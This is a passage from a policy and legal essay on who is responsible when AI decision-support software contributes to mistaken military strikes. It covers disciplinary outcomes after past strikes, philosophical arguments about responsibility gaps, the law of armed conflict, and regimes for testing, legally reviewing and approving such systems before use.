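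The military disciplined 16 people for the hospital attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. None faced criminal charges. The US commander in Afghanistan had concluded that some of them broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But he and the other senior commanders who set the penalties considered administrative measures appropriate because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had affected the mission. U.S. Central Command noted that a reprimand can still block an officer's promotion.

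Doctors Without Borders (2016) called the penalties out of proportion to the harm and unlikely to deter anyone. It also complained that victims could neither sue the US military nor claim compensation. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the military made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families. These payments helped people, but a family that thought its payment too small could not sue for more.

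The changes that followed probably did more to protect future patients than the reprimands did. More than 9,000 personnel received extra training within two months, and the military began loading the no-strike list into its aircraft before take-off. Loading the list beforehand addressed one of the causes, and the military could have done it without punishing anybody.

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US personnel had watched a car for eight hours and concluded that its driver was about to attack the airport, where a bomb had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans three days earlier. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

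The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, questioned 29 people under oath, 22 of whom were directly involved in the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of his findings, attributes the strike to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes). Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he described the failures as "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

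Said left any discipline to the chain of command. According to Good Morning America's *No punishments for deadly US drone strike in Kabul*, the two generals responsible for that decision proposed procedural changes but made no specific recommendation about discipline. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their proposals and punished no one. His spokesman said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability", as quoted in Inquirer News' *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021).

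The third failure involved analysts more directly. In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it was trying to buy aluminium tubes. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. After the invasion a presidential commission found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons, as PBS put it when interviewing its chairmen. The Center's two main rocket analysts told the commission they had not known the dimensions of an earlier Iraqi rocket that used similar tubes, although published reports had given details of it since 1996.

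CBS News' *Intel Failures Analysts Rewarded* reports that both analysts received performance awards in each of the three years before the commission's report. The Pentagon said the awards recognised their overall contribution each year. That may be a fair way to treat staff who do many things well and one thing very badly, but the analysts' colleagues are unlikely to have concluded that missing a published report could harm a career.

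Honest analysts can pass on an invented story, as another part of the 2002 estimate shows. Its claims about biological weapons relied heavily on one informer, codenamed Curveball, whose information proved unreliable. The military branch that handled his reports had not tried to validate them, and analysts discounted early signs that something was wrong. They repeated his story much as a language model might repeat a false statement from its source documents. The agencies could have blamed the analysts for discounting those signs, but blaming a model in the same way would make no sense.

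These cases are famous partly because the failures were so serious, so they are not a fair sample. An analyst caught inventing an informer would presumably fare much worse than the two rocket analysts. Officials also regarded all three failures as good-faith mistakes, which the threat of punishment is least able to prevent. For Kunduz and Kabul, however, the military made that judgment about its own people. Doctors Without Borders had asked for an inquiry by an international fact-finding commission and received no answer. PBS's *Pentagon review says troops didn't violate law in Syria airstrike* (2022) reports that the Pentagon also disciplined nobody for a 2019 strike that killed dozens of people.

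In the earlier formula, *L* for a fatal mistake made in good faith seems to range from a damaged career to nothing. A commander can still rely on the threat of punishment to discourage outright fabrication, but not to make his analysts careful, which probably depends more on habit, training and professional pride. If so, software's immunity to punishment is a smaller disadvantage than it first appears.

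The Kabul inquiry also raises a difficulty for Bovens's definition. The people involved had to answer questions under oath, an official judged their conduct, and two generals could have disciplined them, so the process seems to have met every condition for accountability. But if such inquiries almost always end without consequences, people who go through them will stop believing consequences are possible, which can weaken accountability even if the army keeps every procedure.

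Bovens calls one cause of such outcomes the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders have trouble working out who did what, and each person's share of the fault may look too small to punish. A forum can respond by holding individuals to account in proportion to what they did, as the US military did after Kunduz. It can also hold the person at the top responsible for everyone, or treat the organisation itself as the actor. After Kabul the generals looked for individual fault, did not find enough of it and did not try the other two approaches. Forums will need those approaches more often with software, because it adds contributors, including the engineers who trained the model and the company that sold it.

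### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that software can create a worse problem, in which nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know and control how it will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine describes how it works under given conditions, and a user who ignores the manual takes on responsibility for the result. But a machine that learns from experience changes its own rules as it runs, so the maker cannot predict what it will do and the user cannot control it. Blaming either would be unjust. In Matthias's view, society has to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that they cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

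Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that its programmers are not responsible, because they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people and because its choices go beyond what they programmed. He did not hold the commander who sent it responsible either, because the commander did not choose the target and could not control the choice. Sparrow also ruled out holding the machine responsible, because only something that can deserve punishment can be responsible, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. He held that war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

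Neither argument fully applies to decision-support systems. Matthias worried about systems that rewrite themselves, which a model does not do if its parameters stay fixed after release, though its makers may still be unable to predict its errors. Sparrow's commander could not choose the target, but a commander with a decision-support system can refuse a nomination. However, Wood and Rebera acknowledge that a person included in the process may not be able to intervene when she needs to. If an officer has 20 seconds and no way to check a score, the software comes close to choosing the target, and Sparrow's argument becomes relevant again.

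Wood argues that people remain responsible when they use something unpredictable. A soldier who handles a combat dog cannot see into its mind, and the dog may disobey him. Yet if he releases it in a crowded street and it attacks a child, he is responsible, because judging when the dog might make a mistake is a central part of his job. In Wood's view, people who use opaque systems are like the dog's handler. Even if an officer orders them to use the system, they have to judge whether its use would be lawful and refuse if it would not. He adds that it is impermissible to use a system so unpredictable that nobody can control its effects.

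This reply seems right about the choice to use a system. Suppose a headquarters knows that a system wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians and uses it to search a city anyway. Anyone could have predicted that it would flag thousands of civilians, though not which ones. It is fair to ask the person who approved its use why she accepted that risk and what she did to catch the errors. She would have a better excuse if the system failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, but people have the same excuse when a trusted analyst turns out to be a spy.

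However, the comparison with dogs depends on how well handlers know the system. Wood wants them to take part in its training, try to trick it, and help investigate its failures. Probably few of Maven's users have done any of this, and an analyst who first uses a new model at the start of her shift does not know it as a handler knows a dog. Wood also points out that networked systems can spread one fault to many platforms at once, which dogs cannot do.

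Holding her responsible for the model's errors would fill the gap only by treating her unfairly. She should still have to explain what she checked and why she passed the nomination on, because she can be accountable without being to blame. If she had neither the time to check nor the authority to refuse, the superior who put her in that position has to answer for it, along with the officials who bought and deployed the system.

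## Legal responsibility when a commander acts on opaque advice

Whether an analyst or her superior deserves blame is partly a moral question, but the law of armed conflict also gives both of them duties. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

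The rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) forbids attacks on civilians and civilian buildings. The rule of proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" relative to the expected military advantage. Under the rule of precautions (Article 57), people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The International Committee of the Red Cross states in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that these rules apply to the people who use a system, not to the system itself.

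If the warehouse holds ammunition, the likely death of one night watchman is probably not excessive. If the advice is wrong and it holds irrigation pumps, destroying it brings no military advantage, and the legal question is mainly whether the staff did enough to meet their duty to verify what was inside.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) interprets "feasible" as requiring a comparison of a check's benefit to civilians with its military drawbacks, such as delay or danger to the attackers. Suppose looking up the age of a database entry takes two minutes, so that checking 400 nominations takes about 13 hours of staff time. If one entry in 50 is so old that the building has since changed to civilian use, the checks keep eight civilian buildings off the list. A headquarters planning a campaign could hardly call these checks infeasible,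 though a battery under fire might have to skip them.

Wolf also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could endanger civilians, including the choice of method and of the features used to identify targets. He imagines staff who carefully establish that a factory is military, then order pilots to bomb from so high that they hit a similar civilian factory. The staff's care in identifying the target doesn't excuse their carelessness in planning the attack. On this reading, an officer who lowers a nomination threshold is making a decision about verification, even if he never looks at a building.

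Lack of time is the usual excuse for a missing check, but it is a stronger excuse for a unit under surprise attack than for planners who choose when to attack. Officials told Bloomberg, in a report the Los Angeles Times also ran, that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault on Iran shortened the time for finalising targets, but the United States and Israel chose when to begin. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that checking the school's status was feasible, since journalists did so with open sources. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that AI reduced the opportunity for verification by carrying the faulty intelligence into operations faster.

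### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by asking what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) adds that the commander's assessment has to be reasonable, made in good faith and based on what he knew at the time. The pumps found in the rubble therefore don't count against him, but the age of the database entry may, even if he never saw it, because Article 57 obliged him to have somebody check it.

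Dorsey worries that software will reduce this judgement to a comparison of numbers. Some armed forces use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike needs no higher approval. If the cut-off is five and the software predicts four deaths, the commander can approve the strike himself, but four deaths could still be excessive for a target such as a single lorry. The prediction may also be uncertain, with a realistic range of one to twelve deaths. Dorsey expects commanders to anchor on the first figure they see and give later information too little weight.

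Another weakness of the standard is that it depends on what competent commanders do. If every headquarters accepts high scores without checking them, a commander who does the same can say he behaved like his peers. A court could reply that the whole profession had become careless, but it would need some other measure of care, such as the checks staff made before they had the software.

### When it is reasonable to rely on an unexplained output

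William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a commander may assume a system he receives is lawful to use, because states review weapons and related systems before issuing them. This assumption holds only within any limits set by the review or by the system's instructions for use. Boothby thinks states will demand more trustworthiness where mistakes would be worse. He also asks whether good test results are enough, since a system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons.

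The ICRC says that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and must never rely solely on a system's output to do so. Users must cross-check that output against all other reasonably available information. Otherwise, the person approving the attack becomes a "human rubber stamp". *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions, and so is not a harmless aid.

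These views conflict less than they seem to. A soldier may assume that the rifle he is issued is a lawful weapon, but not that whoever he aims it at is a lawful target. Similarly, Boothby's assumption covers the lawfulness of the scoring model, while the Red Cross is concerned with whether the warehouse is a lawful target. The two views would conflict if the instructions said that scores above 0.95 needed no further checking. A commander who followed those instructions could appeal to Boothby, but Article 57 contains no exception for approved equipment, so the Red Cross's reading of the law seems better to me. Punishing him for obeying the instructions would still be harsh, and whoever wrote them should have to defend them.

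Commanders have always left nearly all verification to analysts, so "verification cannot be delegated" is also too strong if it means that the commander must check everything himself. But he can't delegate the duty to satisfy himself that somebody has verified the intelligence by a method good enough for the target. Völkerrechtsblog concludes that he must therefore assess the reliability of the software that selected and filtered the intelligence, as well as the intelligence itself.

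A commander can meet this duty without knowing why the model scored a building 0.81, but he needs to know how it has performed on similar buildings in similar conditions, and he needs some evidence from outside its database. How much evidence he needs depends on how much time he has and how much harm a mistake would do. A crew with 30 seconds to stop an incoming missile may have to act on a well-tested system alone. A commander who has watched a warehouse for three nights cannot justify relying on the system alone. If civilians normally use the building, as with a school or a house, Article 52 requires him to presume in case of doubt that it is civilian.

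### Intent, recklessness and superiors

Breaking Article 57 is not in itself a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander commits the crime of attacking civilians or civilian buildings only if he intentionally directs the attack at them. If he honestly believes that the warehouse holds ammunition, he does not intend to attack a civilian building, even if he was careless in forming that belief. The crime of disproportionate attack requires him to know that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive.

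Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough to make someone guilty of a war crime. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise, and in 2009 judges of that court concluded that this rule excludes recklessness. Suppose a commander learns that a quarter of the buildings a system has nominated as targets are civilian, has time to check them and attacks without doing so. He might be guilty under the Galić standard, but probably not under the International Criminal Court's rule, because he doesn't know that any particular building is civilian.

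This dispute matters more when software nominates targets in bulk. If a commander approves strikes on 40 nominated buildings, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being civilian, the chance that at least one is civilian is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5 per cent. If a prosecutor charges him over the warehouse, he can still truthfully answer that he thought it 90 per cent likely to be military. Criminal law usually examines one attack at a time, and it is unclear whether a court would treat his near-certainty that the list included a civilian building as knowledge that the warehouse was civilian.

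Opaque advice also gives the commander an honest belief to cite in his defence, since he saw the word "High" in a red box. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence department institute DKI APCSS, argues, however, that a system's records supply the evidence to hold a commander to account. Records would help if they showed that he had opened a warning and ignored it, but they could equally help his defence by showing that the system gave him no warning.

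Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers superiors who did not order a crime. A military commander is liable if he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that forces under his effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and he did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, but someone under his command must have committed a crime. An honest mistake by his staff is not a crime, and a model is not a member of his forces and cannot commit one. Article 28 would matter if analysts were knowingly nominating civilian buildings as targets and he had ignored complaints about it.

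The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN mission that investigated Minab found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of "launching indiscriminate attacks", both in bombing a school there and in a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission did not accuse the United States of bombing the school deliberately. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, and a conviction requires a higher standard of proof than "reasonable grounds". The United States has also not joined the International Criminal Court. A US officer is more likely to face a court-martial, which can convict for dereliction of duty based on negligence alone.

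### State responsibility and war torts

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. A claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it broke one of the state's obligations, but not that any individual is guilty. If six people each contributed a small part to a failure, the state is responsible for all of it. The state is also responsible when nobody can explain the software's score, provided that the staff failed to make a check they should have made.

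Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States bears direct responsibility for the strikes on Minab and Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A state that rejects a finding against it can usually avoid paying compensation, because few courts have the power to hear claims from victims' families.

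State responsibility also leaves out families whose relatives died even though the army did everything feasible to protect civilians. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Domestic law often makes people who blast rock or keep wild animals pay for the damage they cause even if they were careful, and Crootof wanted states to pay on similar terms for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons. In *War Torts* (2022) she extended the proposal to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, whether or not the attack was lawful. This would include harm from attacks based on advice from software.

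War torts would suit opaque systems well, because the night watchman's family would not have to prove what the model did or who should have noticed. They could also make it worthwhile to check a system's advice. If a check costs $50 and one in 1,000 prevents a strike that would cost the army $200,000 in compensation, each check saves an average of $200 in compensation. But a rich state might simply pay and keep bombing carelessly. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and a government that disputes a UN finding of war crimes seems unlikely to volunteer to pay for lawful attacks as well. Crootof's proposal would supplement criminal law and state responsibility, which would still be needed to condemn unlawful acts.

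### The warehouse strike, person by person

The imagined strike on the warehouse shows how these rules divide responsibility for a single mistake. As before, the building is civilian, the database still lists it as an army depot after five years without a review, and the scoring model nominates it only because an officer lowered the threshold. Suppose this officer also approved the model for use, and the commander told his staff to clear 40 files an hour.

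| Person | What they knew | Rule that could reach them | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data custodian | Thousands of entries were overdue for review, but nothing about this one | Military rules on keeping records | Discipline at most |
| Developer | The model gave old entries as much weight as new ones, as the manual stated | Contract, product liability | Probably none |
| Approving officer | A lower threshold would add wrong nominations, but nobody had tested how many | Article 57, dereliction of duty | Discipline possible |
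| Analyst | She had not opened the sources or seen inside the crates | Article 57, dereliction of duty | Discipline possible, depending on her workload |
| Legal adviser | The file said "ammunition store" and gave no date | Professional duty to advise the commander | Probably none |
| Commander | The one-page summary, and how little time his staff had | Article 57, the reasonable-commander standard | Discipline possible |

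Nobody listed in the table is guilty of a war crime under the Rome Statute, because nobody knew that the building was civilian. Since his staff committed no crime, the commander is not liable under Article 28 either.

Article 57 applies to people who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which plainly includes the commander and probably the analyst. It should also include the approving officer on Wolf's reading, since the threshold determined which buildings the staff would consider. It does not obviously include the custodian, although his neglect of the database did as much as anything to cause the strike. The developer told the army about the weakness, and US law generally protects a military supplier that built what the government approved and warned of the dangers it knew about. If the company had hidden the test result, it would lose that protection and might be prosecuted for fraud.

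The commander seems to me to bear the most responsibility. He could not have known about the pumps, but he knew that his staff had 90 seconds for each file, and a reasonable commander would have asked what they were leaving out. The legal adviser could have asked how old the evidence was. That is more a factual question than a legal one, but an adviser who never asks it can only confirm that the attack would be lawful if the target is an ammunition store.

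The state is probably responsible, because the army was in no hurry and could have found the old entry with one click. The family therefore has a good case in principle, but there may be no court where they can bring it.

Suppose instead that the enemy had stored ammunition there until a week earlier, the custodian had confirmed the entry that month, and the analyst had studied new film for an hour under the usual threshold. Then everyone did what was feasible, the state broke no rule, and nobody is liable. Only war torts or a voluntary payment would compensate the family. This gap would exist without any software, so it is not the responsibility gap that philosophers attribute to learning machines.

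### The same strike with a human analyst

A second analyst could replace the scoring model, working from the same film, intercepted call and database entry and reporting that the building is very likely an ammunition store. The developer and the approving officer would no longer be involved, and whoever trained her and assigned her to the job would take over part of their role. The duties of the commander, the legal adviser and the state would stay the same. If she made an honest mistake, she would be no more guilty of a war crime than anyone else in the table.

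Her presence does change which checks are feasible. The commander can ask her that night how she knows the lorry came from an army depot, and she may tell him that she is relying on the database. With the model, somebody would have to open the sources or run it again without the old entry. According to Boothby, investigators can usually identify, understand and learn from a person's error after a strike, but with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. The psychological experiments described earlier suggest that he is too confident about people, though an analyst could probably report that she had relied on an old database entry.

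The law distinguishes most sharply between an analyst and a model when the advice is dishonest. Suppose the second analyst knew about the pumps and wanted the warehouse destroyed because of a grudge against its owner. She could be guilty of a war crime even if the commander was innocent, because the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through somebody else. If he should have known what she was doing, he might also be liable under Article 28. A model can be neither the perpetrator nor the subordinate whose crime the commander answers for, but a developer who deliberately trained one to nominate civilian buildings could be guilty in the same way as the analyst.

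A real case suggests that little changes when wrong advice is given honestly. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out its location wrongly, and the databases meant for catching such mistakes did not show the embassy at its current address. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought that the aircrew should bear no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had misinformed them. The committee also wrote, in a passage that Wolf quotes, that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The United States paid $4.5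 million to the victims and their families but denied that it was legally obliged to.

### The moral crumple zone

When liability is spread this thinly, the person closest to the failure may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. It argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that the automation normally flew for them, and public attention afterwards concentrated on their mistakes.

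In the warehouse case, the log records that the first analyst had the file open for 95 seconds, did not click on the link and deleted the word "possible". There is no equally detailed record of the five years in which nobody reviewed the database. Detailed records of what users do can therefore make the last user look guiltier than the people who arranged her work, unless investigators also collect records about those people.

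*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in military teams of people and AI, warns that responsibility may go unattributed because an operation was so complex, or that somebody may assign it unfairly to manage the political fallout. The Minab strike so far looks more like the first case. An internal US account called it a "human error", according to Völkerrechtsblog, but the government has not publicly said who made the error.

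Surveys give Elish's idea only partial support. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of the US public, varying how much a drone system did by itself before a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the system's autonomy increased, so the public does seem to consider how much control an operator had. But a decision-support system leaves the final decision to a person, and people blamed the operator most at that end of the scale. Even when the operator is blamed less, the blame may still be unfair. If it falls by much less than the operator's control does, the operator is still a crumple zone.

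In a civilian experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the developer of an AI system more than the person who used it or the AI itself. They also rated the developer as a greater cause of the harm than the user, with average ratings of 71 and 62 points, although the ratings depended heavily on which version of the story participants had read.

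Neither study refutes Elish's claim, because it is about where organisations, courts and the press put the blame. Survey participants have no career or contract to protect, and the researchers tell them what part each person and machine played. After a real strike, the public may know only what the armed forces choose to release, and an analyst's 95 seconds are easier to explain than a neglected database.

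## Testing, approval and assigned responsibility before use

No analyst nominates targets on her first day. She first passes a course, security staff investigate her before they let her see secret material, and a supervisor certifies her for a speciality such as vehicles or buildings. If she turns out to be incompetent or a spy, the people who passed, cleared and certified her have to explain why. Armed forces can put software through similar steps before a headquarters relies on it:

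| Analyst | Decision-support system | Who has to answer for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Course and exam | Operational test | The testers, and the official who accepted their report |
| Security clearance | Checks on the software, its data and its supplier | The security official |
| Certification in a speciality | Approval for a stated task, region and data source | The approving official |
| Requalification for a new job | Renewed approval after an update or a change of use | The system's owner |
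| Supervision | A named owner, and an officer in each unit | The people named |

In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, treats language models as junior lieutenants and rates them on character, competence and control, much as military leaders already judge subordinates. He combines results from an existing suite of tests into one weighted score, though he concedes that current tests measure transparency and accountability poorly. A single score can also hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a model that scored 95, 90 and 25 would tie with one that scored 70 on all three criteria. No agency would clear an analyst who had failed her background check, however good her exam marks, and approval of a model should likewise require a minimum score on each criterion.

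### Independent operational testing

An operational test shows whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. A developer can show that a detector finds lorries in stored images, but an operational tester gives it to a targeting cell at night, with a poor data link, camouflaged lorries and 40 files to review in an hour. She should also include some target nominations she knows are wrong, to see whether the staff catch them. She must not work for the supplier or for the officials under pressure to deliver the system. If her findings are unfavourable and an official issues the system anyway, he has to justify that decision.

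In the United States, Congress created an office in 1983 to oversee operational tests, after complaints that the armed services were evaluating their own systems. The office reports to the defence secretary and to Congress on the programmes on its oversight list, but other officials decide whether forces will use a system. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems. Five months later Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to 46. The services run most of the tests, so the cut does not necessarily make the tests worse, but it leaves fewer people to notice when a service has not tested a system rigorously enough.

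CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can pass its tests and still fail six months into use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the Pentagon maintain evidence for explicit claims about a system throughout its life. For example, the claim that a detector finds 95 per cent of lorries in open desert by day might be filed with the test report and the origin of the training images. If a unit using the detector then moves to a forest, anyone who reads the file can see that the evidence no longer supports that use.

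### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article places no duty on suppliers. It binds the United Kingdom but not the United States, although Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

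Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises. On a narrow reading it does not, because software that scores buildings as possible targets does not itself injure anyone, and states do not review maps or telephones either. On a broader reading, a "method of warfare" is any way of conducting hostilities, which includes using such scores to choose targets across a city.

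The broader reading seems better for software that contributes to a judgement the law regulates, such as whether a building is military or how many civilians an attack would kill. A lorry detector and a casualty estimator would then need review, but a fuel calculator would not. The choice of reading also affects commanders, because Boothby's view that a commander may assume an issued system is lawful depends on somebody having reviewed it, and a state that follows the narrow reading may never have reviewed it.

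A legal review can also miss the main danger, because lawyers rely on testers for the facts. They may find a detector lawful for marking vehicles without knowing how often it is wrong in a town. A review of one version does not necessarily cover the next. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell what the lawyers considered or whether there was a review.

### Approval for a stated task, region and data source

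A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for. A vehicle detector's domain might be open desert, by day, in video from one type of drone camera. An approval limited to that domain binds the people who use the system as well as those who built it. It also makes misuse easier to identify, because an investigator can compare what a unit did with what the approval allowed.

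The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, contains the most detailed public rules of this kind. It covers object detection in surveillance as well as decision-support tools that suggest courses of action. It excludes common office software only when the output carries little risk. The rules would therefore apply to an analyst who pasted a target file into an office chatbot, though her headquarters might not realise it.

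Under JSP 936, staff must define the domain in which a system has performed acceptably and tell its operators what that domain is. Testers must cover the whole domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely when given inputs from outside the domain. Units must monitor whether they are still operating within it. If the context of use changes, somebody must re-examine how people control the system and who is accountable for it. An expert "should" also check outputs that support important or risky decisions, but in the directive that word means recommended practice, not a requirement.

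The level of approval depends on the ethical risk. An individual service or organisation can approve systems with minor or moderate risks, while major risks go to a defence-wide body. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, one of its most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, which is a weakness because they may not. For example, a project team might rate a targeting system as a moderate risk because an analyst will check every nomination. If the analyst then has only 90 seconds for each file, the safeguard does not work as intended, and the approval probably came from too low a level.

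JSP 936 also contains something close to the parity argument. It accepts that individual outputs may be impossible to explain and emphasises performance instead. Where software replaces human decision-making, a project may be able to argue that the software carries no greater risk than the people did. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how often the people were wrong, and most intelligence organisations do not track this.

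The directive binds the ministry's staff but is not an act of parliament. It applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) records a minister telling parliament in October 2025 that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI built in the ministry. The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a supporting handbook for practitioners, but the ministry has not generally released the second part, which contains guidance on assessing ethical risk. CSIS adds that the duty to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" has not yet been made concrete. For now, units can claim to comply whether they check daily or yearly.

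### Renewed approval after an update

An update can improve a system on average and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version of a detector labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. The new version corrects 40 of the 50 errors but mislabels 25 images that the old one got right, so it labels 965 correctly. A headquarters that compared only the totals would install the update, but it should not do so if 20 of the 25 new errors are ambulances labelled as military lorries. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update.

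A different camera, new standing instructions to a language model or a lower threshold should trigger a fresh approval, as new parameters should, because each can change which buildings appear on a list. In the warehouse case, an officer lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 without testing the effect. If the approval had specified 0.85, he would have needed permission from the system's owner, who could have asked how many wrong nominations to expect.

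American rules on updates are weaker, at least in the documents that programme staff use most. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for acquiring software. At each decision they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance. The guidance was consistent on cybersecurity but weak or absent on training data, what should trigger retraining and how to manage declining performance. Most of the AI-specific guidance was in supplementary documents, so each programme office had to work out for itself how to apply it.

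Lugo and Davis's list of 20 relevant documents, as of November 2025, omits the testing office's December 2024 manual, so the gaps may be smaller than they found. They also studied what instructions require for planning, and a careful programme office could do much better than that. They recommend a special route for AI within the existing pathway, not a separate system.

Other American policies address parts of the problem. Under the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems but does not clearly cover a separate platform that only recommends targets. Wood notes that the directive calls for personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of AI but does not explain how they should acquire it.

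More recent policy favours speed. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for the department's users to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. Thirty days may be enough to retest a lorry detector, but a language model that advises on open questions is harder to retest. Engineers could run the new model on a fixed set of old cases, but analysts would need time to compare its answers with the previous model's.

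### Accreditation by intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies use "accreditation" in two senses that a commander could easily confuse. Security accreditation means an official has accepted the risk of running the software on a secret network. It does not show that the software's answers are right. Analytic accreditation means the model has met a standard for the quality of its output.

In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a pilot scheme of the second kind, to assess computer-vision models for satellite imagery against a common standard. It also began a course to certify people who build or use such models. Certifying people as well as models makes sense, because someone who does not know a good model's limits can do harm with it. Under such a scheme the agency is responsible for the standard and for its assessment of the model, while the headquarters is responsible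 for using the model as the agency intended. The scheme would fail if a headquarters treated accreditation for one kind of image as a general recommendation, or bought an unaccredited model because it was available sooner.

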